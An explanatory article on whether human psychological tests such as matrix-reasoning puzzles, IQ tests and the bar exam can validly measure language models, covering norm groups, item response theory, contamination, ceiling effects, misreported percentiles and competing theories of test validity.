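# Whether human psychological tests can validly measure AI systems

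## How a human test score gets its meaning

A psychological test is a standard set of questions or tasks that psychologists use to infer traits they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or personality. Psychometrics is the study of how to build such tests and how far to trust them. Schools, clinics and employers use the scores to describe people and predict how they will do later. Researchers now also give these tests to language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and reply in text. OpenAI published its GPT-4 model's results on academic and professional exams alongside the distribution of human scores. Others have given models IQ tests and personality questionnaires, a practice that *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) surveys and rejects. *Large language model psychometrics*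 (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of testing machines this way to a 1964 program by the computer scientist Thomas Evans that could solve parts of intelligence tests.

Interpreting 20 right answers out of 28 as a measure of someone's reasoning requires a theory of the trait and a lot of data on how other people answered. Test makers collected that data only from people. Whether the same score means the same thing for a language model depends on how much of the theory and data applies to the model.

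*Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* (Koch, Spinath and colleagues, 2022) describes a free collection of puzzles that psychologists call matrix reasoning tasks. In the paper's example, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last cell empty. In each row, the third cell combines the corner marks of the first two. The first two cells of the bottom row have marks in all four corners between them, so the right answer is a cell with all four corners marked.

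The puzzle is an item, the term for one question or task in a test. Psychologists use it as a sign of fluid reasoning, not to find out whether a person can fill in corner marks. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis of ability tests, defines fluid reasoning as the ability to solve novel problems without relying on previously learned information or habits. Fluid reasoning is a construct, a trait that psychologists infer from behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the equations behind a test, a latent variable stands for the construct. Each test-taker has an unobserved value on this variable, which the analyst estimates from the answers.

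A single puzzle is poor evidence because people make mistakes and guess. Tests therefore contain many items, and test makers check the total score's reliability, which is its consistency across items or occasions. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) distinguishes reliability from validity, which concerns what the test measures. If the corner marks were so faint that only sharp-eyed people could see them, the scores might be very consistent but mostly measure eyesight.

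### From a trait to a score

Koch and colleagues began with the trait, fluid reasoning, and then wrote items for it. Each of the 220 puzzles combines one to five of six rules. One is the addition rule from the corner-mark puzzle, and others remove elements from a cell or rotate them along a row. The researchers used simple shapes that are easy to tell apart so that differences in visual perception would not be mistaken for differences in reasoning, and an algorithm confirmed that every puzzle had a solution. Test-takers build their answer from 20 elements because some people, when given a short list of options, skip the reasoning and work by elimination.

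The researchers then gave the puzzles to 2,561 applicants to German medical schools. Each applicant received 28 puzzles online, 22 from one of ten sets and six that were common to all the sets. Because everyone received the same six, the researchers could place all the puzzles on one scale, even though each applicant saw only a small part of the collection. Applicants solved 16.8 puzzles on average, and only 25 applicants solved all 28.

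Koch and colleagues then fitted a measurement model, the equations that link answers to the latent variable. Their model, which comes from item response theory, gives the chance that a person solves a puzzle from the person's ability and the puzzle's difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the level of ability at which a person has an even chance of success. Discrimination is how steeply the chance rises with ability around that point. Fitting the model helps identify puzzles that able people miss as often as everyone else, which don't help measure ability. One puzzle did not fit the equations, and the researchers excluded it from the estimates. Largely as the design predicted, the remaining puzzles tended to be harder when they combined more rules (a correlation of .53). Reliability was high, at .92 on coefficient alpha, an index that approaches 1 as scores on the items in a test become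 more strongly correlated.

These numbers depend on the combination of puzzles, people and test conditions. Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, calibrated a different collection on 1,501 American adults, who had four answer options and 30 seconds per puzzle. They too found that extra rules made puzzles harder. The design of the wrong options also had a large effect, although it isn't part of the definition of fluid reasoning. When the wrong options were slight variations on the right answer, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than on equally complex puzzles whose wrong options were designed differently.

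To find out whether a set of items reflects one trait or several, psychologists use factor analysis. It starts from the correlations among many items, or among many tests, and looks for a smaller number of latent variables that would account for them. In the simplest case the score $X_i$ on item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the test-taker's value on the latent variable, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for the item, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, and $\lambda_i$ is the factor loading, which expresses how strongly the item reflects the latent variable. Items with high loadings on the same factor go together: people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Among people, scores on ability tests of all kinds correlate positively, and *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes how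 these correlations yield a general factor of intelligence. A factor summarises how the members of a group differ from one another, so one test-taker alone, human or otherwise, cannot have a factor structure in this sense.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges human abilities in three levels, with the general factor at the top, 17 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term working memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The model shapes current tests. For example, according to *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), an IQ test, split its old perceptual reasoning score into separate visual-spatial and fluid reasoning scores, which brought it closer to the CHC abilities.

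To tell whether a score is high or low, a test needs a norm group, a sample of people whose results other scores are compared with. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports that the WAIS-5 norm group was 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, whom the test makers examined in 2023 and early 2024 and matched to the US census by age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. By convention, the average result becomes an IQ of 100, and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, becomes 15 points. *Test norming*, an account by the test publisher Pearson, acknowledges that staff use some judgment, for instance in how they group the data and smooth out irregularities in the sample.

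The meaning of a score depends on the norm group. Among the medical-school applicants, the standard deviation was 7.8 puzzles, so someone who got 20 right scored about 0.4 standard deviations above the average, or 106 on an IQ-style scale. Koch and colleagues suspect that applicants are a preselected group, though they cannot say how strongly preselected. If so, the same 20 correct answers would rank higher against the general population. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, uses a separate term, "user norms", for figures from self-selected test-takers and other groups that do not represent a well-defined population.

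### How a language model takes a test

A language model receives text, and often images, and returns text. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probability of every possible next token at each step. The tester can have the system always take the most probable token or let it draw one at random, with a setting called temperature to control how varied the replies are. With random draws, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

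For the corner-mark puzzle, the tester has to decide whether to supply the picture or describe the eight cells in words. A description removes the need to see anything, and a careful one may partly reveal the rule. The tester also needs a substitute for clicking on elements, perhaps a numbered list. The tester must also decide whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning, which, as Ye and colleagues note, can improve results on reasoning tasks, and whether to allow tools such as a program that runs code. Human testing settles such matters in advance through standardisation, which means giving everyone the same test under the same detailed rules. Contamination is another problem with language models. If the puzzle or a close copy was in the training data, the system may reproduce an answer it would not otherwise have found.

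In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) illustrate the procedure with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They gave 17 language models one item at a time, with the original instructions and answer options, and added instructions to discourage refusals. They ran each test five times at the default temperature and used a short program to extract the number of the chosen option from each reply. Minor rewording left the answers acceptably stable, but reversing the order of the options, which has little or no effect on people, made them much less consistent.

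Jung and colleagues left out coefficient alpha and factor analysis, both routine for human tests, because these require a sample of individuals and it is unclear what a sample of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues raise the same difficulty. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, but many derive from a handful of originals. It is also unclear whether one language model corresponds to one person. Some researchers treat each model as one person, while others instruct a single model to play many characters and analyse the replies as if they came from a population.

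### Four claims from one score

Suppose that a language model solves 20 of the 28 matrix puzzles. Someone might cite the result in support of any of these claims:

1. The language model can solve these puzzles, or most of them.
2. It is better at them than another AI system.
3. It performs at the level of certain people, such as medical-school applicants or the average adult.
4. It has fluid reasoning, the ability that the puzzles measure in people.

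Right answers are nearly enough to support the claim that an AI system solves the puzzles in a test. The tester should also report the wording, settings and tools, and repeat the test often enough to rule out luck. This modest claim holds even if the system memorised the answers during training, because they are still correct.

To rank two AI systems, the tester must also give both the same items under equivalent conditions, find a gap larger than the variation between runs, and have some assurance that neither system had an advantage from its training data. The order can also depend on the mix of items. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average favours whichever system is better at law. They still consider rankings useful, and cite work in which researchers rebuilt the test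 sets of two image-recognition benchmarks and found that accuracy changed but the order of the systems held. They think this stability extends only to systems with the same training data.

The serious disagreement starts with the comparison to people. It requires a clearly described group who took the same items under comparable conditions, and "comparable" is hard to define. Zorowitz and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per puzzle and Koch and colleagues set no limit, but neither rule has an obvious equivalent for a machine that can write out pages of reasoning in that time. Giving a language model an IQ score makes this kind of comparison and places the model within a norm group it does not belong to. Even a fair comparison would cover little beyond these puzzles. When a person from the norm group does well on matrix puzzles, we can expect decent results on many other mental tasks, because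 the scores correlate in people. Sühr and colleagues see no reason to assume this for language models, which may match a human sample on one task and score far below or above it on the next.

Saying that the language model has fluid reasoning is a claim about what produces its answers. For Cronbach and Meehl, attributing a construct to someone means expecting that person to act in certain ways in other situations, and the attribution is only as good as the evidence for those expectations. Human fluid reasoning has plenty of such evidence, including links to educational attainment, success at work and health. A new human test still needs evidence of its own, and Koch and colleagues had no data yet on whether their puzzles agreed with other reasoning tests or predicted anything later in life. For a language model, researchers would need to collect such data anew, along with evidence of measurement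 invariance, which means roughly that the items reflect the same trait in the same way as they do in people. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to interpret the score as a human trait without this evidence. The loadings estimated on people may not hold for language models, or the trait itself, which psychologists devised to describe how people differ, may be a poor description of how language models behave.

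One reasonable reply is that the definition of fluid reasoning refers to novel problems, not brains, so a system that solves puzzles unlike anything in its training data has at least some claim to the ability. This argument holds only if the puzzles are novel to the system and its success extends beyond one format, and a count of right answers cannot establish either.

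## What an IQ figure for a language model says

In July 2026 the website Tracking AI, which gives IQ-style tests to language models, published a score of 136 for several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No language model had passed 130 on this test before. Tracking AI keeps the puzzles unpublished to make it less likely that they end up in training data. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, also gives scores of 130 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and roughly 117 to 123 for the next-highest systems. Its headline puts GPT-5.6 above 99% of humans.

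An IQ is a norm-referenced score, meaning that it gives a test-taker's position within a norm group. If $X$ is the number of right answers, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation in the norm group, then

$$z = \frac{X - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

An IQ of 136 is therefore $36/15 = 2.4$ standard deviations above the average. IQ scores are designed to roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, on which 99.2% of people score below 136 and about one in 122 scores higher. About one in 44 scores above 130.

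News reports often convert IQ scores to percentiles incorrectly. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says that only about 1% of people reach 130, but the normal curve gives 2.3%. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* instead understates the percentile, placing 136 above about 98% of people.

### What is left when the test-taker is not a person

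*Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* argues against giving IQ tests to language models because the tests' construct, items and norms all come from studying people and so have nothing to do with differences among language models.

Some comparisons are still meaningful. If the norms are sound and the language model took the same items under the same conditions as people did, a score of 136 means that it solved as many puzzles as a person at the 99.2nd percentile. A score can be placed in a distribution regardless of what produced it.

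People usually use an IQ score to predict performance on other tests. If two tests correlate at $r$ in the norm group, the best linear prediction for someone who scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean on the first test is $rz$ on the second. With a correlation of .5, a person who scores 2.4 on matrix puzzles should score about 1.2 on the other test, better than 88% of people. But $r$ describes the people in the norm group, and nobody knows its value for a language model, so the model's score doesn't support the same prediction.

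### How Tracking AI arrives at its numbers

The site uses two tests. One is the online practice test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with IQs in the top 2%. It has 35 matrix puzzles, and anyone can take it. Mensa International hosts a version "for entertainment purposes only" and credits Olav Hoel Dørum with the questions and scoring. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* distinguishes this home test from the authorised one, which the society gives to people over 16 under controlled conditions. So Mensa would not accept the practice test's estimate even for a human.

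The other is the unpublished test behind the July results. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, Tracking AI's Maxim Lott created it to check whether OpenAI's o1 had done well on the public test only because of its training data. CryptoSlate reported that it has 100 questions. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš (2025) describes both tests as giving results on an IQ-equivalent scale, but lists the opacity of private tests among the uncertainties. Neither Jaš nor ETtoday identifies a norming group of people who took the unpublished test. Without one, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ must come from another source, and "one person in 122" is calculated from a normal curve, not from the scores of people who attempted these puzzles.

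Lott explained his procedure for the public test in *AIs ranked by IQ*, a March 2024 post. GPT-4 had failed when he gave it the puzzles as images. He noticed from its answers that it sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. He then described all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that "a smart blind person could, in theory, accurately draw the question". GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers over two attempts with these descriptions, for an IQ of 85.

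Mensa Norway's test gives no score below 85. Lott saw that each question was worth three points in that range and extended the scale downward at the same rate. He calculated that random guessing earns 63.5 on the extended scale. That figure is exactly right if each puzzle has six answer options, because a guesser then gets 35/6, or about 5.8, right on average, which is 7.2 fewer than GPT-4 and therefore about 21.5 IQ points lower. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (June 2025) charted Tracking AI's results, with GPT-4o at 63 and Grok 3 at 60 when they received the puzzles as images. In a person, an IQ of 63 suggests serious difficulty with reasoning, but here it means that the answers were no better than random guessing.

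Because each puzzle is worth about three points, a few answers can noticeably change a system's standing. Voronoi listed Claude Sonnet 4 at 127 on the public test. Eight days later Mr. Branding (2025), a marketing blog, listed it at 118 on the same test. The nine-point difference is about three puzzles, but it moves the system from the top 4% of people to the top 12%. Tracking AI averages scores over recent runs (seven for o3), which reduces this noise but evidently leaves much of it.

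### The top of the scale

Every test has a limited number of hard items, and scores become less precise near the limit. If each right answer on the public test added three IQ points, 13 right answers would give 85, 25 would give 121 and all 35 would give 151. The real rate may differ at the top, but the estimate fits o1's result of 25 right answers, which The Deep Dive described as smarter than nine out of ten people. In 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score that, by this estimate, would take a perfect or almost perfect paper. Jaš fitted a straight line to the best monthly scores and projected 170 on the public test by September 2026, which may be higher than the test can give.

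A perfect score only establishes a minimum, because it doesn't show how much harder the questions could have been before the model got them wrong. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, ChatGPT took the verbal parts of an IQ test and reached the highest attainable score on two of them, one on general knowledge and one on what pairs of words have in common.

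The unpublished test may have a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and the versions that work from images all scored 136. This would happen if all of them had run out of puzzles they could get credit for, but it could also happen if closely related systems fail on the same few items. The published scores don't show which explanation is right. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) notes that the leading systems cluster tightly and takes this as a sign that they are converging, but a shortage of hard questions would also produce tight clustering.

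Measuring higher IQs requires both harder puzzles and people who can solve them. In a sample of 2,020 people, the size of the WAIS-5 norm group, the normal curve predicts about 17 people above 136, fewer than three above 145 and fewer than one above 150. An IQ of 170 corresponds to one person in about 650,000. Norm groups include practically no one at that level, so the number comes from extending the curve past the data.

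Practice tests probably have a lower ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* examines why the readers of one website reported an average IQ of 138, a level that only about one person in 200 reaches, and suggests that one online test stops working somewhere between 130 and 140. All the leading language models now score in or near that range.

### Words for pictures, and no clock

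Human norms for matrix puzzles come from people who looked at pictures. A written description can give away part of the rule, but it can also make a puzzle harder, because a person sees symmetry at a glance in a picture but would have to reconstruct it from a list of coordinates. Either way, the verbal version is a new test, and norming it would require reading the descriptions to a sample of people and counting their right answers.

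Scores used to depend heavily on whether the puzzles were presented in words or as images. Mr. Branding gives o3 an IQ of 133 when the puzzles are in words and 86 when the same puzzles are images. On the human scale, the first score is in the top 1.4% and the second is in the bottom 18%. By July 2026 the gap had closed for the leading system, GPT-5.6, whose image versions scored level with its other versions on the unpublished test. Puzzle format is therefore no longer an objection to the newest scores, but it is still an objection to a graph that joins them to the scores from 2024.

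Time is harder to account for. The public test is timed, so a human score depends partly on speed. Some people would solve more puzzles with an extra hour, but the norms count those puzzles as failures. A tester who lets a language model reason without a time limit is comparing its untimed performance with people's timed performance. Averaging the model's scores over many attempts also departs from the human procedure, since people in a norm group normally take a test once.

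### One number for an uneven profile

*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models on a broader set of tasks, with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual problems. The sections came from a self-scoring IQ test first published in 1996, and the researchers set the temperature to zero to keep the answers as stable as possible (Petrova, 2026, *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*). The smallest systems, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored between 89 and 110, and the largest between 111 and 131.

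The results behind these totals varied widely by type of question. GPT-4 got 79% of the verbal questions right and 53% of the numerical ones. The leading systems had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text (95th percentile) and 103 on images (58th percentile). No system got more than 20% on problems with a missing number, and all of them scored zero on counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern. These systems are old now, and these particular weaknesses may well be gone, but adding up the sections can still hide uneven results.

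It is partly a mathematical difficulty. Suppose that a test-taker has scores of $z_1$ and $z_2$ on two tests that correlate at $r$ in the norm group. The combined score is

$$z_{\text{total}} = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2r}}$$

If scores on two tests correlate at $r = .6$ in people, someone who has an IQ of 130 on both gets a combined IQ of about 134. The total is higher than either part because fewer people do very well on both tests than on one. How much higher depends on $r$, so a language model's total depends on a human correlation even if each part has been scored fairly. If abilities correlate differently in language models, the total misstates how unusual the combination is.

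*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2024), an older study, reports a more extreme profile on the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Most of the language models tested scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on working memory, which involves holding and rearranging strings of digits and letters, though this may not be memory in the human sense. On verbal comprehension, they were consistently at or above the 98th percentile. The models that could process images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles on perceptual reasoning. In IQ points, these scores are at least 139, at least 131, and between 54 and 81. The average of 139, 131 and 54 is 108, which suggests a slightly above-average person, but a person with those three scores would be very unusual, and a psychologist would look for a cause.

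An IQ figure for a language model also depends on the instructions it was given and any other models that helped it, which a leaderboard leaves out if it lists only the product's name. Abdelkarim and colleagues tested Microsoft's Bing Chat in its creative, precise and balanced modes, which ran on the same underlying system with different hidden instructions. Petrova reports that the creative mode reached 132 and the balanced mode did worst. In another experiment, one language model answered, a second criticised the answer and a third suggested a revision. Small models improved when a large one criticised them, but large models got worse with a small critic.

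### Compared with whom?

The best-known dispute over whom to compare an AI system with concerns a law exam. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the system had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers take to enter the profession. Its score of 298 out of 400 was around the top 10% of test-takers.

Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, asked which test-takers those were. The figure of 90% was close to what he got from the February sittings of the exam in Illinois. But many people who sit in February do so because they failed in July, and they score well below the usual candidates. Martínez worked out the percentile again for other groups:

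| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers. GPT-4's total score was about average compared with people who went on to qualify as lawyers, but its essays were poor. Martínez also doubted the essay marks because of how the graders had worked, although he replicated the multiple-choice score.

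Which row to use, if any, depends on the question. The last row suits someone deciding whether to replace a junior lawyer, while someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 would pass needs the pass mark, not a percentile. Even a comparison with the relevant group has limited use if University of Sydney (2026) is right that passing the bar exam predicts competence in humans but not in AI systems.

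An IQ score already includes a comparison with a group of people, so the choice of group is less visible. The Wechsler tests, for example, score people against others of their own age, and a language model has no age. Jaš projected that by late 2026 AI systems would surpass the cognitive abilities of more than 99.87% of "all living people". That percentage is the share of a normal distribution that falls below an IQ of 145. No IQ test has norms for all living people, and solving matrix puzzles is only one of many cognitive abilities.

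### What the figure is good for

The people who publish these scores often claim less than headline writers do. Jaš calls the IQ scale a pragmatic way to measure progress and says he is not suggesting that the systems think as humans do. Abdelkarim and colleagues value IQ tests as a standard way to track language models over the years, and also discuss the tests' limitations.

The figures are a reasonably good record of progress. The best score on Tracking AI's unpublished test was about 70 in May 2024, about 125 in September 2025 and 136 in July 2026. If the puzzles and the scoring stayed the same, language models got much better at solving them, even if the norms are faulty. The trend was also fairly predictable. Jaš's straight-line projection was 140 by June 2026, a little above the actual result. The public test is a worse guide, because its puzzles are online and the best systems already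 score close to the maximum. Jaš suspected that answers had leaked because older systems did better on it than on the unpublished test.

The scores can also be used to rank AI systems, but only systems that took the same test, which is easy to overlook when every site reports in IQ points. In May 2026 a different site, AI IQ, put GPT-5.5 at about 136, according to VentureBeat, while no language model had yet passed 130 on Tracking AI's unpublished test. Anyone who combined the two lists would conclude that GPT-5.6 was no improvement on GPT-5.5.

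The number of puzzles solved would serve both purposes as well as the IQ, without suggesting a comparison with people that the norms can't support. From the start, Lott offered this option to readers who wanted something more concrete than an IQ. His 2024 table had one column for the number of right answers and another for how often each system beat a million simulated guessers.

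## What it takes for a test to measure an ability

Suppose a language model solves 25 of the 28 matrix puzzles that Koch and colleagues gave to medical-school applicants, well above the applicants' average. Whether the puzzles measured its fluid reasoning depends partly on how it found the answers and partly on what it means to measure an ability, which psychologists disagree about. Three of their accounts of validity suggest different ways to check whether a test measures an ability, and these can lead to different conclusions.

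### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl were interested in traits for which no outside standard is good enough to check a test against. They imagined a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to describe how well the test predicts sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Anxiety, but not ambition, would explain the test's other correlations in the example: .68 with an existing anxiety scale, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and almost none with career aims or social class.

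Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that link a construct to behaviour and to other constructs. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from these laws, so we will know exactly what anxiety is only when we know all the laws that involve it. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores match what these laws predict.

The network of relationships around human fluid reasoning predicts that someone who solves 25 puzzles will do well on other reasoning tests and probably at school. Researchers can check some of these predictions on a language model, such as whether it also solves unfamiliar problems in other formats, but school results have no clear equivalent.

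Although Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people, nothing in their logic excludes machines. They pointed out that physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, despite measuring them by entirely different methods, because one theory covers both. A theory that explained reasoning in both people and language models could likewise justify using the same term for both. Without such a theory, failed predictions are hard to interpret. If a language model solves the puzzles but fails at other reasoning problems, a researcher could conclude either that the puzzles don't measure reasoning in language models or that their reasoning is a narrower ability than people's. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that scientists have some freedom to choose which part of a theory to revise. They also warned that two people who mean different things by a word can draw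 opposite conclusions about a test from the same evidence.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) treats validity as a matter of degree and shows how to set limits on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. This leaves at most 84% that does. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the creative share is 36%, and the true figure would lie between 36% and 84%.

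A researcher could try this on a group of language models by correlating their puzzle scores with the number of similar puzzles in their training data. But the calculation only works if reasoning ability is independent of exposure. If the models that reason best were also trained on the most data, we can't tell from the correlation how much of the score comes from exposure.

### Causes instead of correlations

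Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test scores.

This rules out tests that merely correlate with the attribute. Height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. The networks that psychologists can draw are also too loose to single out one trait. For example, "whatever goes with general knowledge and against criminal behaviour" describes intelligence and many other things.

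The causal claim is that differences in intelligence among people produce differences in their scores. It doesn't require a quantity called intelligence that operates inside each person and produces the answers. One language model taking one test therefore can't show whether the claim holds for language models. A researcher would need to compare several systems, or several versions of one system, and ask whether they differ in fluid reasoning and whether those differences produce the differences in their scores. If the score differences come from how well each system reads images, the puzzles don't measure fluid reasoning in these systems, however well the scores predict other things.

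By this definition, a test is either valid for an attribute or not, regardless of its precision. A bathroom scale with unsteady readings still measures weight, though imprecisely.

Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study the processes that lead from the attribute to the score, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. For a matrix puzzle, this means finding out whether the test-taker works out the rule and applies it. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended studying processes, and gave the example of a US Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. But they counted studies of process as one kind of evidence among several.

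The requirement that the attribute exist is hard to meet, even for human tests. Fluid reasoning in people may be a convenient summary of several abilities rather than a single attribute. Anyone who rejects a language model's score because fluid reasoning may not exist in such systems therefore has reason for some doubt about human scores too.

### A chain of inferences

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, evaluates interpretations of scores, not tests. The same reading test can be a measure of skill at answering questions about passages, of reading comprehension, of verbal aptitude or of intelligence, and the broader interpretations need more assumptions. Kane asks the tester to write out the whole argument that leads from the score to the conclusion, and then to gather evidence on its weakest links. For the language model, the argument might go like this:

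1. It solved 25 of these 28 puzzles.
2. It would solve about as many on another run, or in another set built from the same rules.
3. It would do well on reasoning problems that look quite different.
4. It succeeds because it works out rules that are new to it.
5. It is therefore good enough for a job that requires such reasoning.

An argument of this kind can fail in part. Kane's main example is an algebra test that a college uses to decide which students are ready for calculus. If the test demands a lot of reading, both the claim about algebra and the claim about readiness become doubtful. If the calculus teacher also covers the necessary algebra, a low score no longer shows that a student is unready, but it still shows weak algebra. Similarly, if a language model solves the puzzles but fails on problems that look different, the failure undermines the claim that it has a broader ability,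 but not the claim that it can solve the puzzles.

Kane pays particular attention to assumptions that nobody states because they are normally safe. For example, testers assume that test-takers can hear the instructions, which they need to check again when a test-taker is deaf. More generally, an argument about scores is meant for some population, and applying it to an individual assumes that the individual belongs to that population. A language model doesn't belong to the population that any human test was meant for, so a tester has to reconsider all the assumptions that are safe with people.

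The drawback of this approach is that the tester chooses the claim. Someone who claims only that a language model can solve matrix puzzles can easily defend that claim, but it isn't very interesting.

### A calculator, a leaked answer key and a short program

A pocket calculator would get a perfect score on an arithmetic subtest of plain sums. In people, arithmetic scores correlate with scores on other ability tests, but the calculator can't attempt the others, so Cronbach and Meehl's network gives the wrong predictions for it. On the causal definition, the calculator outscores a child because its circuits carry out a fixed procedure, not because it has more numerical reasoning. Kane's method supports the claim that the calculator does sums correctly, even more strongly than for a person, who might get tired. It doesn't support the further claim that the calculator can reason with numbers,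 since the calculator can't do the simplest word problem. On all three accounts, then, the calculator's score doesn't measure reasoning, but none of them implies that the subtest is a bad one for children.

They differ more about a person who has seen the answers in advance. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor one. On the causal definition, the test can remain valid even though this person's score is worthless, because differences in reasoning still cause most of the differences in everyone else's scores. Kane's approach deals most directly with the individual score, because the interpretation assumed that the problems were new to the test-taker, which is false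 for this person.

Now suppose the person who saw the answers is also an excellent reasoner. Everything a high score predicts about this person comes true, but the score came from memory and would have been just as high if the person reasoned badly. Correlations with other tests can't reveal this, so a researcher has to ask what produced the answers. The same could happen with language models, since a larger model trained on more data may both remember more puzzles and reason better. Across a group of such models, puzzle scores could predict success on new problems even if every model had answered the puzzles from memory.

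A score can mislead even when no answers have leaked. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that scored near the human average on a range of IQ tests. Sanghi and Dowe wrote it specifically for this kind of question, and it had no general ability. Its score depended on which kinds of question they had provided for, so they could have raised it by adding a routine for another kind, without making the program any better at reasoning in general. Unlike the person with the answer key, the program could answer new questions, as long as they were of a familiar kind. Its results would therefore pass the second step of the argument above but fail the third.

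The program was later used to answer a challenge from Douglas Detterman, the editor of the psychology journal *Intelligence*. In 2011 he offered to develop, with his editorial board and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research, a unique set of tests for a computer and give it "an actual IQ score", though he doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the challenge had already been taken up in 2003 by this program, which was far smaller than IBM's quiz-playing Watson or its chess computer Deep Blue.

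The reply doesn't fully answer Detterman, because Sanghi and Dowe's program took existing tests and he was offering a new one. A stored answer key would fail on a new test, and so would a program written for the old kinds of question if the test contained new kinds. But a programmer who knows what IQ tests usually contain could prepare for a good part of a new one. The 2003 program also showed that a machine can get an average IQ score without anything we would call intelligence, so the score alone isn't enough evidence of intelligence. This doesn't mean that language models work the same way, since nobody writes a separate routine for each kind of puzzle they solve, and they can do much besides IQ tests.

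### Why the same score says more about a person

IQ tests are useful for people even though a short program can get an average score, because no person is built like the program. People solve matrix puzzles with the same brain they use for everything else. Someone who can work out the rule in a three-by-three grid can almost always also follow a conversation, remember what happened yesterday and notice when an answer makes no sense. The test doesn't need to measure these other abilities in people, because people who do well on it nearly always have them, but a machine with the same score may not.

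Cronbach made a similar point about single items in 1971, in a remark that Kane quotes. Answering an item takes dozens of processes, from hearing the directions to combining complex ideas. He argued that we can call the item a test of one process only if we are certain that everyone can and will carry out all the others.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose that a puzzle score is the sum of a part that depends on reasoning, $R$, and a part that depends on seeing the figures correctly, $P$, and that the two are unrelated. The share of the variation in scores that comes from reasoning is then

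$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R) + \operatorname{Var}(P)}$$

Almost everyone can see the simple shapes in Koch and colleagues' puzzles, so $P$ hardly varies among people. If the standard deviation is 7 puzzles for $R$ and 1 for $P$, reasoning accounts for $49/50$, or 98%, of the variation in scores. If a group of language models differed as much in seeing as in reasoning, with a standard deviation of 7 for both, reasoning would account for only half of the variation. If the models all reasoned equally well and differed only in how they read images, it would account for none. The puzzles and the way each score comes about are the same in all three cases.

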